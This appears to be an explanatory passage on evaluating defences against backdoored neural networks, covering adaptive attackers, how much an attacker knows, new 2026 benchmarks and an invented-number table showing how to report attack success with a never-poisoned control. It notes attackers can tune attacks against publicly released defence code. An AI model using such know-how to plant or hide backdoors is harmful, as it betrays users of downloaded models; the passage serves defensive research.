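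An adaptive test still needs a never-poisoned network as a control, since an optimised trigger may fool any network, backdoored or not. If the adaptive attack fails, the researcher has ruled out that attack and perhaps close variants. Trying several different attacks gives stronger evidence.

### Is an all-knowing attacker realistic?

Researchers who propose defences can reply that few real attackers are fully informed. Someone who plants poisoned images on the web doesn't know who will collect them, which network the collector will train or which clean images the collector holds. A defence that fails only when the attacker knows all of this could still stop most attacks. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* acknowledges that adaptive attacks are sometimes hard to design, and calls only for a "reasonable attempt", especially when a defence makes strong assumptions.

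The reply is convincing for the clean set and the random choices made during cleansing, which an outsider would rarely know, but it is much weaker for the method itself. About 80% of the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed provide code, and a defender who isn't an expert will probably use it with the default settings. An attacker can download the same code and test attacks against it.

A sensible test would therefore give the attacker the method and its default settings but not the clean images or random seed. Also testing a fully informed attacker would show how much the defence relies on secrecy. If ASR were 5% when the attacker doesn't know the clean images and 60% when they do, the defender would have good reason to keep those images private and not take them from a public dataset.

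### New benchmarks in 2026

Several projects this year have responded to parts of this criticism. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) provides a benchmark that measures how well attacks hide in several ways. Only 9 of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues examined had reported how well attacks hide. Other researchers can add attacks or measures without rewriting the rest of the benchmark. But its ready-made models are all ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or a small subset of ImageNet, so it doesn't address the reliance on small datasets and one type of network.

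Other papers deal with federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. *BackDFL* (2026) compares defences for systems with no central server, using seven datasets and both classical and adaptive attacks. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) covers settings where the parties hold different information about the same records. It recommends reporting ASR, accuracy and overhead, and testing with several attackers whose targets may conflict.

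*When Does Trust Help?* (2026) studies defences for systems that detect network intrusions. Its attacker knows the defence and adapts the attack to it, and the researchers report statistical tests and non-significant results. They acknowledge that their attacker is weaker than some recent ones and that they tested only one network design and one type of trigger. None of these three projects directly tests whether a downloaded image or language model is safe after cleansing, but their approach would also work for that.

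### A reporting table

The next table uses invented numbers to show how a paper could report one defence. The classifier has ten classes of equal size, and ASR excludes images of the target class. Each figure is a percentage averaged over ten complete runs, with its 95% interval. The standard attack uses an ordinary patch, while the adaptive attacker knows the defence and its default settings.

| Model | Trigger tested | Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
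|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | Standard | No | 1.0 ± 0.2 | 94.0 ± 0.1 |
| Never poisoned | Standard | Yes | 1.4 ± 0.3 | 92.2 ± 0.3 |
| Never poisoned | Adaptive | Yes | 2.6 ± 0.5 | 92.2 ± 0.3 |
| Backdoored, standard attack | Standard | No | 99.0 ± 0.4 | 93.5 ± 0.2 |
| Backdoored, standard attack | Standard | Yes | 3.1 ± 1.3 | 91.5 ± 0.4 |
| Backdoored, adaptive attack | Adaptive | No | 92.0 ± 2.0 | 93.1 ± 0.3 |
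| Backdoored, adaptive attack | Adaptive | Yes | 38.0 ± 10.7 | 91.2 ± 0.6 |

The intervals come from the spread between runs. With ten runs and a standard deviation of $s$, the half-width is

$$2.262\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{10}}$$

For the adaptive attack on the defended model, $s$ is 15 points, which gives 10.7.

A paper that included only the two rows for the standard attack on a backdoored model would report a fall in attack success from 99.0% to 3.1%. The defended never-poisoned model has a rate of 1.4%, so 1.7 points of the remaining 3.1% could come from the backdoor, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.0. The defence has removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect, but probably not all of it.

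The defence leaves 35.4 points more ASR than the control against the adaptive attack (interval 24.7 to 46.1). The trigger itself can't explain this, since its ASR is only 2.6% on never-poisoned models that went through the same defence. The adaptive attack would have looked like the weaker of the two attacks if ASR had been measured without a defence.

The defence lowers accuracy by 2.0 points in the model with the standard backdoor and by 1.8 points in a model without a backdoor, so nearly all of the loss occurs even when there is nothing to remove. The paper should also report the largest accuracy loss in any one class and the ASR in the worst run. With this much variation between runs, an ASR of about 60% in the worst of the ten would be unsurprising, and a defender who cleanses a model only once could get that result.
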